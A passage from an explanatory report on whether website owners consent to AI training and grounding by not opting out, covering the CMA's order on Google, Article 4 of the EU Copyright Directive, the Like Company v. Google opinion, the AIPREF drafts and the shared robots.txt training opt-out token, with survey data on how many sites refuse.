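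Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027, so there is no public account yet of how well it has complied. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires the report to cover how many publishers have used each control and how Google has tested that the controls work. The CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary. If the summary includes the number of refusals, it will help show what website owners choose when they lose less by refusing, but not what owners who never heard of the controls would have chosen.

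### Does the order treat silence as consent?

Some organisations told the CMA that publishers had agreed to crawling only so that Google could show their pages in search results and link to them. Others wanted Google to ask before any AI use. PPA suggested a consent banner in Search Console, so that publishers would not have to find the controls themselves. The CMA did not take up either point. It described its order as "independent of policy on copyright", which the UK government was still working on.

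Google and its allies still worried that the order would interfere with that policy. The *Response to Consultation* from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected to "interference with ongoing government policymaking". Google argued that it would face heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. It will, at least in the UK, but the Act allows the CMA to treat Google differently because those rivals don't run a search engine that publishers can't realistically leave.

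The order requires Google to let publishers opt out, so the CMA's rules don't stop Google from using pages until their owners refuse. But the CMA did not decide that owners who don't opt out have agreed, or that earlier uses were lawful. The order therefore doesn't show that a regulator accepts silence as permission, though Google might cite it as evidence of that.

The CMA's January draft notes also described publishers as deciding "whether to give consent" to Google, but its June notes describe them as deciding whether to "exercise the controls". The later wording suits an opt-out better, because a publisher who has never opened Search Console has made no decision that could be called consent.

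The finding that publishers had no realistic choice about crawling is more useful to them because it weakens any claim that they accepted AI Overviews by continuing to allow Googlebot. Mehta described much the same conduct as voluntary, but the conclusions are compatible because he was asking whether publishers and Google had made an agreement, while the CMA was asking whether publishers had a reasonable alternative. A US court would not have to follow the CMA, and a judge in a copyright case might want to see the evidence the CMA redacted.

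Google's argument that publishers consent should become stronger as the order takes effect and publishers learn about the new controls. But in 2027, a British newspaper's failure to refuse will be weaker evidence of consent if refusing would also remove it from Top Stories.

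## The EU rule that owners must reserve their rights

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive lets a company copy a web page for text and data mining without asking the owner, unless the owner has reserved that right. Some people dispute whether this rule covers AI training. If it does, a company may train on a page when the owner has not reserved the right.

Even so, silence is not consent. When somebody dies without a will, the law divides the estate among the relatives. The missing will affects who inherits, but nobody concludes that the dead person chose those shares. Under Article 4, the permission likewise comes from the legislature, and an owner who does nothing leaves it in place.

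### What Article 4 permits

Article 4 of the directive requires EU member states to allow, in their national law, "reproductions" of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, one of the independent advisers who propose a solution to a case before the judges decide it. His opinion of 3 November 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, is the first at the Court on generative AI.

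Szpunar concluded that training a language model involves copying protected works, so a company needs either permission or an exception. He also concluded that Article 4 generally provides the exception, within two limits that *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. First, the company must have lawful access to the works, so it may not collect training text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. Second, owners may refuse, but for online content they must do so in machine-readable form.

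The difference between this exception and an implied licence matters most for website owners who know nothing about AI training. The licence in Field v. Google depended on what Field knew, so the same reasoning would not apply to a bakery owner who has never heard of Google-Extended. Article 4 would still apply to the bakery's pages, because it does not depend on what the owner knows.

The exception is also narrower than consent could be, because an owner can consent to any use, while Article 4 covers only copying for text and data mining. Making a work available to the public falls under a separate right in EU law. Failing to reserve rights may therefore leave an owner unable to stop Google from training on an article, but it does not give Google permission to publish the article's text in an answer.

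### Is a terms page machine-readable?

Many websites forbid AI training in their written terms but have a robots.txt file that allows every crawler. Whether they have reserved their rights depends on what "machine-readable" means.

According to Cornelißen, Szpunar named robots.txt as the usual way to refuse and expressly mentioned Google-Extended. Szpunar thought a reservation in a site's terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He considered common standards ideal, and the IETF's AIPREF group is drafting one.

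The table applies this reading to the imaginary news site and its flood report.

| What the site has done | May a company copy the report for training? |
|---|---|
| Left robots.txt open and made no other statement | Yes |
| Disallowed Google-Extended | Google may not, for Gemini. Other companies have their own tokens |
| Forbidden AI training on its terms page and left robots.txt open | **Uncertain:** it depends on what crawlers can reliably understand |
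| Put the report behind a paywall, which the company gets round | No, because the access was unlawful |

Owners are most likely to be caught out by the case in the third row. Suppose the terms page reads, "Nobody may use this site to train AI models." Any current language model can understand that sentence, and a company that sells such models would struggle to deny it. But a crawler that fetches the flood report doesn't receive the terms page with it. It would have to look for that page, work out which document applies and interpret it, on millions of sites and in dozens of languages. Google could argue that crawlers do not do this reliably, even if a chatbot could do it for one site.

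Vague terms weaken the owner's position. The websites that carried Associated Press stories in the Meltwater case banned commercial use of their content. A person might read that as ruling out AI training, but software would have to determine whether training counts as commercial use and whether the ban was meant to cover mining.

The result of a test based on what crawlers can understand also changes with the technology. The same sentence on a terms page might have failed the test in 2020 and passed it in 2026. Owners who rely on such a sentence can't know whether their reservation was valid when a company copied their pages, and may find out only in court.

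An open robots.txt file should not count as withdrawing an owner's written refusal of AI training, because the owner has to let Googlebot in to appear in Search. Still, an owner who objects to training would be wiser to add a rule refusing Google-Extended, which would settle most of the question for Gemini, than to leave it to a judge.

Google can't claim that its systems are unable to read a token it invented. The remaining doubt is whether the reservation covers Search's own AI models, which Google's definition of the token does not mention. An owner could argue that EU law, not Google's product documentation, determines what a reservation covers. Google could answer that the owner chose a token with a published meaning and could have written a broader reservation.

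A site's robots.txt file is not stored with the site's pages in a public dataset such as Common Crawl, so a company that trains on the dataset may never see the owner's refusal.

Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to the EU's AI Act as an aid for owners who want to check whether a company respected their refusal. The Act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. This summary may help a publisher whose whole archive is a notable source. It's unlikely to help the bakery, because a summary of a web-scale dataset is very unlikely to list every small site.

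### Whether Article 4 was meant for generative AI

The directive dates from 2019, more than three years before Google released a public chatbot, so publishers and authors can reasonably doubt that lawmakers meant to let companies build chatbots from their work without paying.

The exception's wording favours the AI companies. Lawmakers defined mining as "any" automated technique for analysing text, and did not limit the information it may generate. Training fits that definition fairly easily, because the software analyses text for statistical patterns and stores the result as parameters. Szpunar examined the exception's text, context and purpose, and found no reason to exclude training.

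The objection is that earlier text mining produced information about texts, whereas a language model produces more writing. The objection to relying on the Google Books ruling in the US is much the same.

The dispute then depends on the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception must be confined to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Opponents have good grounds for arguing that the second and third conditions are not met. Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar himself wrote that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue.

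He nevertheless found that training passed the test. Schrepel lists other premises in the opinion that support this result: copyright does not protect owners from competition as such, and licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs. The right to refuse also supports it, because a newspaper that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights and then negotiate, so the exception does not prevent it from selling them. This argument is reasonable for a newspaper with lawyers, but much weaker for a blogger, who has probably made no reservation and to whom no AI company would offer a licence.

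The European Publishers Council, a trade body, objects to the whole arrangement. It argues that blocking crawlers is unsuitable for managing copyright in AI training because it "places the responsibility on" publishers. Article 4 does place the responsibility on rights holders, and the US Copyright Office rejected an opt-out rule for much the same reason.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* urges the Court to be cautious and calls the case "factually murky". The society, a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. It thinks this would not solve the problems of creators' consent or how to share the revenue. A rule requiring permission for all training might strengthen Google's position, because large companies can afford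 licences that a European start-up can't.

### Like Company v. Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), somebody later asked Gemini to summarise the article, and its answer included a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, the pool's dimensions and critics' opinions, none of which were in the article.

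The publisher Like Company sued Google in a Budapest court, claiming that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and had repeatedly reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It relied on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the same directive, not on copyright in the articles. Article 15 lets publishers in the EU control how internet services use their publications online. It covers only regularly updated publications that inform the public about news or other topics, so the bakery would not have this right.

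The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions on 3 April 2025. Two concerned whether training on press articles falls within the publisher's right to control copying and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it. The other two concerned whether a chatbot's answers may copy an article or make it available to the public. The Court of Justice's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as concerning text "partially identical" to a publisher's website, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot summary full of invented details.

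At the hearing on 10 March 2026, Rátz, a representative of Like Company, told the judges that Google had used the company's articles "continuously and without consent and compensation". Google answered that chatbots generate new text rather than retrieve stored articles, Courthouse News reported. That reasonably describes a model working from its parameters alone, but it leaves out grounding, in which the model uses retrieved content to write its answer.

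Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two training questions. His reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. He gave his views on Article 4 for completeness and described some of his views on these hypothetical matters as provisional. If the judges follow his advice, their judgment will not settle whether the Article 4 exception covers training.

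Like Company also warned that companies could avoid EU copyright law by moving their servers abroad. If EU law does not cover training in the United States, a reservation under Article 4 gives site owners little protection against models trained there. Whether the law applies abroad therefore matters to them at least as much as the meaning of "machine-readable".

For chatbot answers, Szpunar considered grounding an online use of the article and concluded that EU law could apply to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) describes two cases in which he thinks grounding infringes the publisher's right to control copying. In the first, the chatbot accesses the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall or an effective technical block on scraping. In the second, its answer reuses the article's form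 of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The second case may be narrower than publishers expect. Suppose Gemini retrieves the flood report and answers that the river rose two metres and that the town closed three roads. The reader may have no reason to open the article, so the news site loses a visit. That loss alone does not make the answer unlawful, because Google has taken only facts, which the right does not protect. The site would have a claim if the answer, even in paraphrase, followed the reporter's way of telling the story closely enough for a reader to recognise it.

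The right to control making an article available is harder to infringe. The article's expression would generally have to be recognisable in a chatbot's answers about it systematically, not just once. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures that counter them credibly and effectively. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures.

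He also thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. The invented details make Like Company's case harder, because a summary with more invented material reproduces less of the article. The press publishers' right protects a publisher's investment in its publication and does little about false attributions, even though a false summary might annoy the publisher more than an accurate copy would.

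By early December 2026 the judges were still deliberating. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind them. The Hungarian court will still decide the dispute, but the judges' ruling will bind it and other national courts that face a similar question.

### Google's implied-consent argument

Google told the Court that a publisher who leaves articles freely accessible has implicitly consented to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this argument, which is very close to the claim that letting Googlebot crawl a site means agreeing to AI uses.

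His reason, in the opinion as Schrepel quotes it, was that blocking crawlers through robots.txt "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". The bots that collect pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index pages for search, and Google uses the same ones for both. Leaving a site open to crawlers is therefore poor evidence that its publisher accepts the use of its pages for chatbot answers.

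Google could reply that publishers were able to block the Google-Extended token and stay in Search. This reply is weak against Like Company's claim, which covers a period that began more than three months before Google introduced the token. Google also did not list grounding in the Gemini app among the uses the token covered until April 2025, almost a year after that period ended. The reply is stronger for articles that Gemini retrieves today.

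In another case, Streamz, Szpunar gave a second reason for treating publication and reuse separately. The case concerns a Belgian law on payment for online content, which subsidiaries of Google and other companies are challenging. In his opinion of 19 November, he accepted that the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers themselves put their work on an online service. But if an internet service reuses an article that a publisher has already put online, the reuse is "an autonomous act" within the publisher's exclusive right, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). This reason would still apply no matter how good Google's controls became.

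The same conduct by the owner therefore has different results for training and for answers. Suppose the news site has an open robots.txt file and has not reserved its rights anywhere. On Szpunar's reading, Google may generally train on the flood report, because an exception allows it and the owner has not opted out. Google may not rely on the site's openness to reuse the report's recognisable wording in a Gemini answer, because the owner's silence does not license that use. Szpunar did not treat the owner as having agreed to either use.

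### Can publishers afford to refuse?

A right to refuse is less useful if owners lose readers by using it. Szpunar thought his interpretation left publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

Schrepel thinks the opinion contradicts itself here, because eight points earlier Szpunar recorded that blocking Google's bots could hurt a site in Search. A publisher that blocks them risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can draw on another. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, of which 18 had no source. None was sourced to a competition authority, although five such authorities, including the UK's CMA, have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

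The first half of Schrepel's criticism is less persuasive now that publishers can refuse both Gemini and AI Overviews without leaving Search. But the second half doesn't depend on crawlers. If twenty newspapers covered the flood, Google needs only one newspaper's report to answer a question about it, so a newspaper that refuses alone has little bargaining power, though it would have more with an exclusive story.

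In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. The investigation had been running for eleven months when Szpunar gave his opinion, but he did not mention it. The European Publishers Council calls blocking Googlebot "self-defeating" because the lost visits would go to other websites and Google would not have to change anything.

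The Commission can ask whether Google used its position in search to obtain articles on terms publishers would otherwise have refused. Like the CMA, it does not have to decide whether publishers permitted the copying. A finding against Google would also make Article 4 harder to defend as a fair compromise for the period before the new controls, because the exception assumes that owners who object are free to reserve their rights.

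## The shared AI training opt-out announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. The Anthropic engineer who designed it said that Anthropic had started work on supporting it too. Once it works, a website owner will be able to refuse AI training by all four companies with two lines of text. Google may then argue that owners who leave those lines out have accepted training.

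Ordinary robots.txt rules cover fetching a page but not its later uses, and Google-Extended covers those uses only for Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have their own product tokens, so an owner who objects to all AI training has to find every token and add new ones as companies launch them.

### Content Signals and the AIPREF drafts

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. An owner can add a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt to state what companies may do with a page after fetching it. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), a proposal to the IETF, defines three categories of use, which are search, AI input and AI training. Search means building an index and showing results from it, but not AI-written summaries. AI input means giving a page to a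 model to ground its answers. AI training includes fine-tuning. Under these definitions, Google's AI Overviews count as AI input, but Google regards them as part of Search.

The IETF already had a working group on the subject, AI Preferences (AIPREF), which began in early 2025. According to Cooper, its work grew partly out of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable refusals. The group divided the work into a vocabulary, which defines the uses that preferences can cover, and an attachment draft, which specifies how owners attach their preferences to pages.

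Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses in the version dated September:

- **AI training** is using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- **AI use** is giving a page to such a model as input, unless the user provided the page directly. This covers grounding.
- **Search** is using a page in an application whose main purpose is to select pages and direct people to them. Results must link to the source, and any extract must help people judge whether the page is relevant. Summaries don't count.

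The search category includes training models to interpret queries and rank pages. An owner who allows search therefore allows that training, even if they have refused AI training, as long as the company uses those models only for search in this narrow sense. If Google used the same model to rank pages and write AI Overviews, training that model on the flood report would go against the owner's refusal. Google told the CMA that its models often serve several purposes, so this definition could affect it a great deal.

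Cooper reports that the group has mostly agreed on training and search but is still arguing about grounding. In August, Keller and Thomson published a version with no category for grounding. They added one within a month, along with an open question about what "directly" means. For example, it is unclear whether a reader who gives a chatbot the address of the flood report and asks for a summary has provided the report or only pointed to it. Search engines now write answers and chatbots look things up, so some product will fall on both sides of almost any boundary between search and AI use. Keller and Thomson warn that neither version reflects the group's consensus.

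Keller and Thomson's vocabulary lets a website owner's preferences mark each use as allowed or disallowed. If the owner states no preference about a use, the preference is treated as unknown, and they take no position on what a company should do then.

The attachment draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), proposed a new kind of robots.txt line called Content-Usage. The imaginary news site could use it like this.

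```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /archive/ train-ai=y

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

A crawler without its own group may fetch both /news/today.html and /archive/2019.html. The owner asks for no training on the first page but accepts it on the second, where the rule with the longer path applies. Googlebot follows only its own group, which has no Content-Usage line, so this owner has told Google nothing about training. The owner would have to repeat the preference in every group. The /drafts/ rule in the first example file has the same problem.

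Crawlers already in use also can't interpret the new line. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt software discards lines it does not recognise. The attachment draft expired in May 2026. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* reports that the only deployments in August were the authors' own demonstrations.

### How Kelley's token works

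In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, puts a training preference in an ordinary robots.txt group. He uses the User-agent line to name a purpose instead of a crawler, so no new kind of line is needed. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces his example.

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
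Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls __usage_ai-training a policy token, and no crawler has that name. The Disallow line is a request that companies not train on anything on the site, and the Allow line makes an exception for the press kit. Kelley explains that the group expresses a preference "in favor" of training on the press kit's pages.

Existing software can read the group because everything in it is standard. Even the unusual name, __usage_ai-training, contains only letters, underscores and hyphens, which RFC 9309 permits in a product token. Before training on /news/today.html, a company can use its robots.txt software to check whether a crawler with that name may fetch the page. The software finds the group, applies the longest-match rule and reports that the page is disallowed. The company's crawlers may still fetch the page, even to collect training data, because the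 group covers only how the page is used after it is fetched. An owner who wants to keep GPTBot away from the server still has to disallow GPTBot.

Companies do need to add one check. If a file has no group for a particular name, ordinary robots.txt software falls back on the wildcard group, but in Kelley's design a wildcard group never matches the policy token. Without this exception, every file that welcomes all crawlers, as Blake Field's did, might count as a statement in favour of AI training, although the owners had only wanted search engines to find their sites.

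A file without the group therefore expresses no preference about training, and Kelley notes that no robots.txt file expressed one when he wrote. A wildcard group does not state the shared preference either, even if it disallows Google-Extended.

Kelley's design also removes the problem of repeated rules. One group applies to every participating company, whatever other groups the file contains.

### What the companies promised

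No company had said by 31 October that it was already reading the token. The table gives each company's plans as it announced them.

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training and Gemini grounding | Explicit Google-Extended rules take priority |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | A tag or header on a single page overrides robots.txt |
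| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Existing rules for its crawlers still apply |
| Anthropic | No date given, but work has begun | AI training, as in Kelley's draft | None announced |

Anthropic's commitment came in Kelley's message to the AIPREF mailing list. By 10 November, Abu-Fadel (2026) had reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic was rolling out support.

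OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* leaves some doubt about whether the opt-out covers fine-tuning. OpenAI does not define "foundational" training, which could mean only the first, general stage. Fine-tuning also changes a model's parameters, so the AIPREF vocabulary counts it as AI training. OpenAI also has not explained what happens if a site refuses training through the shared token but explicitly allows GPTBot, the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data. Sasson advises site owners to keep the two settings consistent.

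Google will apply the training opt-out to grounding as well. John Mueller of Google, quoted by Schwartz, explained that Google will treat a refusal through the token as if the owner had disallowed Google-Extended. Google-Extended covers both uses, so a newspaper that refuses training will also disappear from the Gemini app's grounded answers and lose any clicks from them.

The newspaper can get those clicks back by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also allows Gemini training. The table shows how Google's plan would apply to five versions of the newspaper's robots.txt file.

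| Rules in robots.txt | Shared preference on training | May Google train Gemini on the pages? | May Gemini use them for grounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wildcard group that disallows only /drafts/ | None | Yes, except /drafts/ | Yes, except /drafts/ |
| Google-Extended disallowed | None | No | No |
| Shared token disallowed | Against | No | No |
| Shared token disallowed, Google-Extended allowed | Against | Yes | Yes |
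| Shared token disallowed, Google-Extended disallowed only for /archive/ | Against | **Probably**, except /archive/ | **Probably**, except /archive/ |

The last row could surprise careful owners. Suppose someone used Google-Extended in 2023 to protect an archive, then adds the shared token in 2027 to refuse training everywhere. Google may follow only the older, narrower rule, because Mueller's stated condition is that Google-Extended "is not explicitly specified", and this file specifies it.

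Site owners also can't be sure that the token stops Google from training Search's own AI models on their pages. Kelley uses the AIPREF definition of training, which clearly includes fine-tuning a model to write AI Overviews. But Google plans to interpret the token through Google-Extended, and it has made conflicting statements about whether that control covers Search's models.

### Microsoft's separate grounding setting and its retired tags

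Microsoft will let website owners refuse AI training and still appear in AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the example of a publisher that keeps its articles out of model training while Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, continues to cite them. Owners decide page by page whether to allow grounding, which is the use of a page's content in AI answers. Grounding is allowed by default, but owners can limit it to Microsoft's own products and exclude the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. Neither the training preference nor the grounding preference affects ordinary Bing rankings.

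Google told the CMA that this combination would allow "free-riding". Microsoft's choice makes it hard to argue that training and grounding cannot have separate controls. It doesn't prove that the arrangement would suit Google commercially, because Microsoft has a much smaller search engine and may want publishers' goodwill more than Google does.

Microsoft is also retiring its old controls, including the no-archive tag that Blake Field left off his pages. Google dropped the tag in 2024, but Bing came to use it to keep pages out of Copilot and AI training, according to *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026). On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating NoArchive and a related tag, NoCache, as AI signals.

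From 15 December 2026, owners who still use the tags can set a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's equivalent of Search Console. The preference expires on 30 September 2027. If an owner has set no new preference by 1 March, Microsoft will by default allow grounding on the pages that carried the tags.

Owners may lose the old protection even sooner. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects either new preference on a site, it ignores every NoArchive and NoCache tag there. If the news site has NoArchive on all its archive pages and adds Kelley's group in February to refuse training, Microsoft will stop honouring the tags. Copilot may then start using the archive in its answers unless the owner has also set a grounding preference.

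### The case for a quick signal and the case against

The companies mainly argue that a shared token is more convenient for website owners, who would no longer have to "identify individual crawlers and maintain separate rules", as OpenAI puts it. Google adds that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an easier way to express training preferences, and that discussion of the other AIPREF categories can continue in the meantime.

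It makes sense to let owners refuse training before grounding is settled. AIPREF has worked for nearly two years without producing a standard, mostly because of disagreement over grounding. Making owners wait for agreement would have suited the AI companies better than the owners. The new token also uses AIPREF's definition of training, so it doesn't add a competing one.

Cooper, whose Knight-Georgetown Institute advised the CMA, makes three criticisms. The first is that Kelley's proposal for the token is only an individual draft. Anyone may submit one, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. AIPREF has formally adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts as the basis for its work, but not this one. If owners edit millions of files to suit the four companies, the token could become the standard in practice, whatever AIPREF decides. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works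 on technical standards for publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process, Abu-Fadel reports.

Robots.txt itself worked for 28 years without official status, which weakens the objection that the opt-out lacks formal standing. But the four companies have a direct interest in how much a refusal covers, and they announced their support before the group had discussed the draft.

Cooper's second, more serious criticism is that the companies that run nearly all web search have signed up to a token for refusing training, but there is no matching token for allowing search. She thinks they could have given owners a simple way to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". The group had provisionally settled most of its definition of search, so the delay over grounding doesn't explain the omission. That definition excludes summaries, so a "search only" preference would have kept pages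 out of AI Overviews, and Google may have had more to lose from it than from a training token.

She also argues that attention has shifted from training to what models do when they answer. Penske complained mainly about AI Overviews and AI Mode, and no version of Kelley's group would have kept Penske's articles out of either. A news publisher that is losing readers now may gain little by opting out of next year's training data.

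Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents independent publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid text from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. The CMA's order has a similar gap. Meta has not committed to the token, although a spokesman said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Bannister still thinks the token is worth adding, even with the many other things publishers have to do.

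Traffic data from ScalePost, a firm that measures AI traffic, gives no reason to think that the four companies' crawlers would miss a new group in robots.txt. ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties and counted roughly a billion requests from these crawlers in 30 days. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt, but that is still 1.5 million, or about 1,000 a day for each of 50 properties. A crawler may also rely on a stored copy for up to 24 hours, so it doesn't need to request the file before every page. The data can't show whether the companies obey what their crawlers read.

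As of early December 2026, there were no reports that AIPREF had adopted Kelley's draft or merged it into the attachment draft. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he updates it.

### Will silence mean more after 2027?

The shared opt-out will strengthen, in one respect, Google's argument that a site owner's silence implies permission. Owners can no longer complain that they would have needed to know a different token for each company, and the shared token's name makes the use clear. If a publisher's technical staff have read about the token and not used it, the publisher will have passed up an easy way to refuse. Under the test in Field v. Google, that publisher's silence would be better evidence of permission than silence in 2024.

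But the new convention weakens the argument that a site permits training if it doesn't opt out. Google won Field partly because a missing no-archive tag was generally understood as permission. In Kelley's design, a missing group means the site has stated no preference, which the AIPREF vocabulary records as "unknown". A company that has publicly adopted this system would have trouble persuading a judge that it reasonably took a missing group as permission.

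Google could reply that it has promised only to honour refusals, and that "unknown" lets it choose its own default. Springer reads the draft in much the same way and objects that it treats training as permitted until an owner opts out. He is right about the practical result, since the companies will presumably keep training on pages with no group. But the permission in that case comes from the company's own default or from the law, not from the owner.

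The companies may be content with that. OpenAI called its support for the token voluntary, and on the same day published another post titled *Fair use benefits everyone*. A company can claim fair use even if an owner has refused. In the EU a refusal could have legal force, because Advocate General Szpunar named robots.txt as the usual way to reserve rights. If it does, one robots.txt group addressed to every company would do more for an owner than refusing Google-Extended alone, at least against companies that have committed to reading it.

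After March 2027, the lack of an opt-out will also not always mean that a site's owner accepts AI training. An owner who put NoArchive on every page to keep Microsoft's AI away, but missed the deadline, will look as if they never objected. Because Google ties training to Gemini grounding, a publisher may leave the token out only to keep its links in Gemini.

If an owner states no preference in 2027, that won't show what they thought about earlier training. *Bandits Hail Own Historic Pledge To Respect 'Keep Out' Signs On Barns* (Bilder, 2026) mocks the announcement as a promise by horse thieves to respect signs on barns they have already emptied. A refusal will also take time to work. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a new preference applies only after a crawler has fetched the changed robots.txt file and refetched the page. Microsoft likewise plans to apply its new preferences as it crawls.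 If a crawler fetched the flood report in 2025 and doesn't return, a refusal in 2027 may not apply to that copy.

An Allow line for the token may turn out to be better evidence of consent than silence. An owner who writes "Allow: /press-kit/" under __usage_ai-training has stated a preference for allowing AI training on those pages, so a judge would not have to infer it from the owner letting Googlebot crawl them. An Allow line for Google-Extended is harder to interpret, because the owner may have written it to get clicks.

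## What site owners want, and whether silence counts as consent

Few website owners have expressed any view on AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found a refusal on 0.7% to 3.8% of them, depending on the country. Nearly all the other owners may accept training, or most may never have thought about it. There seems to be no survey of a random sample of site owners, so the evidence has to come from what they put in their files, what they know about those files, and what they lose by refusing.

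### The first wave of refusals

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains in C4 and two other public training datasets made from Common Crawl. About 4,000 were the datasets' largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three datasets. The researchers used the Internet Archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

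A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of several AI companies or web archives from the whole site. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the text in the datasets in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The rise came right after OpenAI and Google introduced their tokens for refusing training, so many owners had probably objected earlier but lacked a convenient way to refuse.

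Written terms ruled out crawling or AI use much more often than robots.txt did. Among the top 2,000 sources, 51.2% of sites had restrictive terms, but only 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt file. In the random sample, the figures were 15.7% and 3.4%. Some terms ban crawling in general without mentioning AI, so not all of them are refusals of training. Still, a company that checks only robots.txt will miss many objections. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee and Hong, 2025) found the same problem in a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Of the samples from its 50 largest domains, 60% came from websites whose terms prohibit scraping.

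Other owners used robots.txt but put in the wrong crawler name. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its crawlers, but did not bar ClaudeBot, which is an Anthropic crawler.

### Which sites refuse now

Roughly three quarters of the 30 large news publishers in Zhao and Berman (2025), *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Startups, which want people to find them and mostly publish marketing and documentation, are at the other extreme. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups and found that 82.1% named no AI crawler. Their company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web scraping, covers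 a broader mix of 11,100 pages. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tracked about 40,000 sites that stayed popular for two years.

| Sites | Date | Share refusing | What counts as refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sources of training text (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 26.5% | Barring an AI company or web archive |
| Random sources of training text (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 3.4% | Barring an AI company or web archive |
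| Consistently popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | October 2024 | 8% to 14% | Barring an AI crawler by name |
| Landing pages (Zyte) | 2026 | 12.7% | Barring an AI crawler by name |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 3.2% | Barring a training crawler |
| Sites in five EU countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 0.7% to 3.8% | Any refusal of AI training in robots.txt or similar files |

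The table shows that large, professionally run sites refuse far more often than ordinary ones, but the definitions differ too much for it to show a trend. Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. A random sample from Slovakia's domain registry gave a refusal rate of 4.3%, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list.

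### Google-Extended and GPTBot

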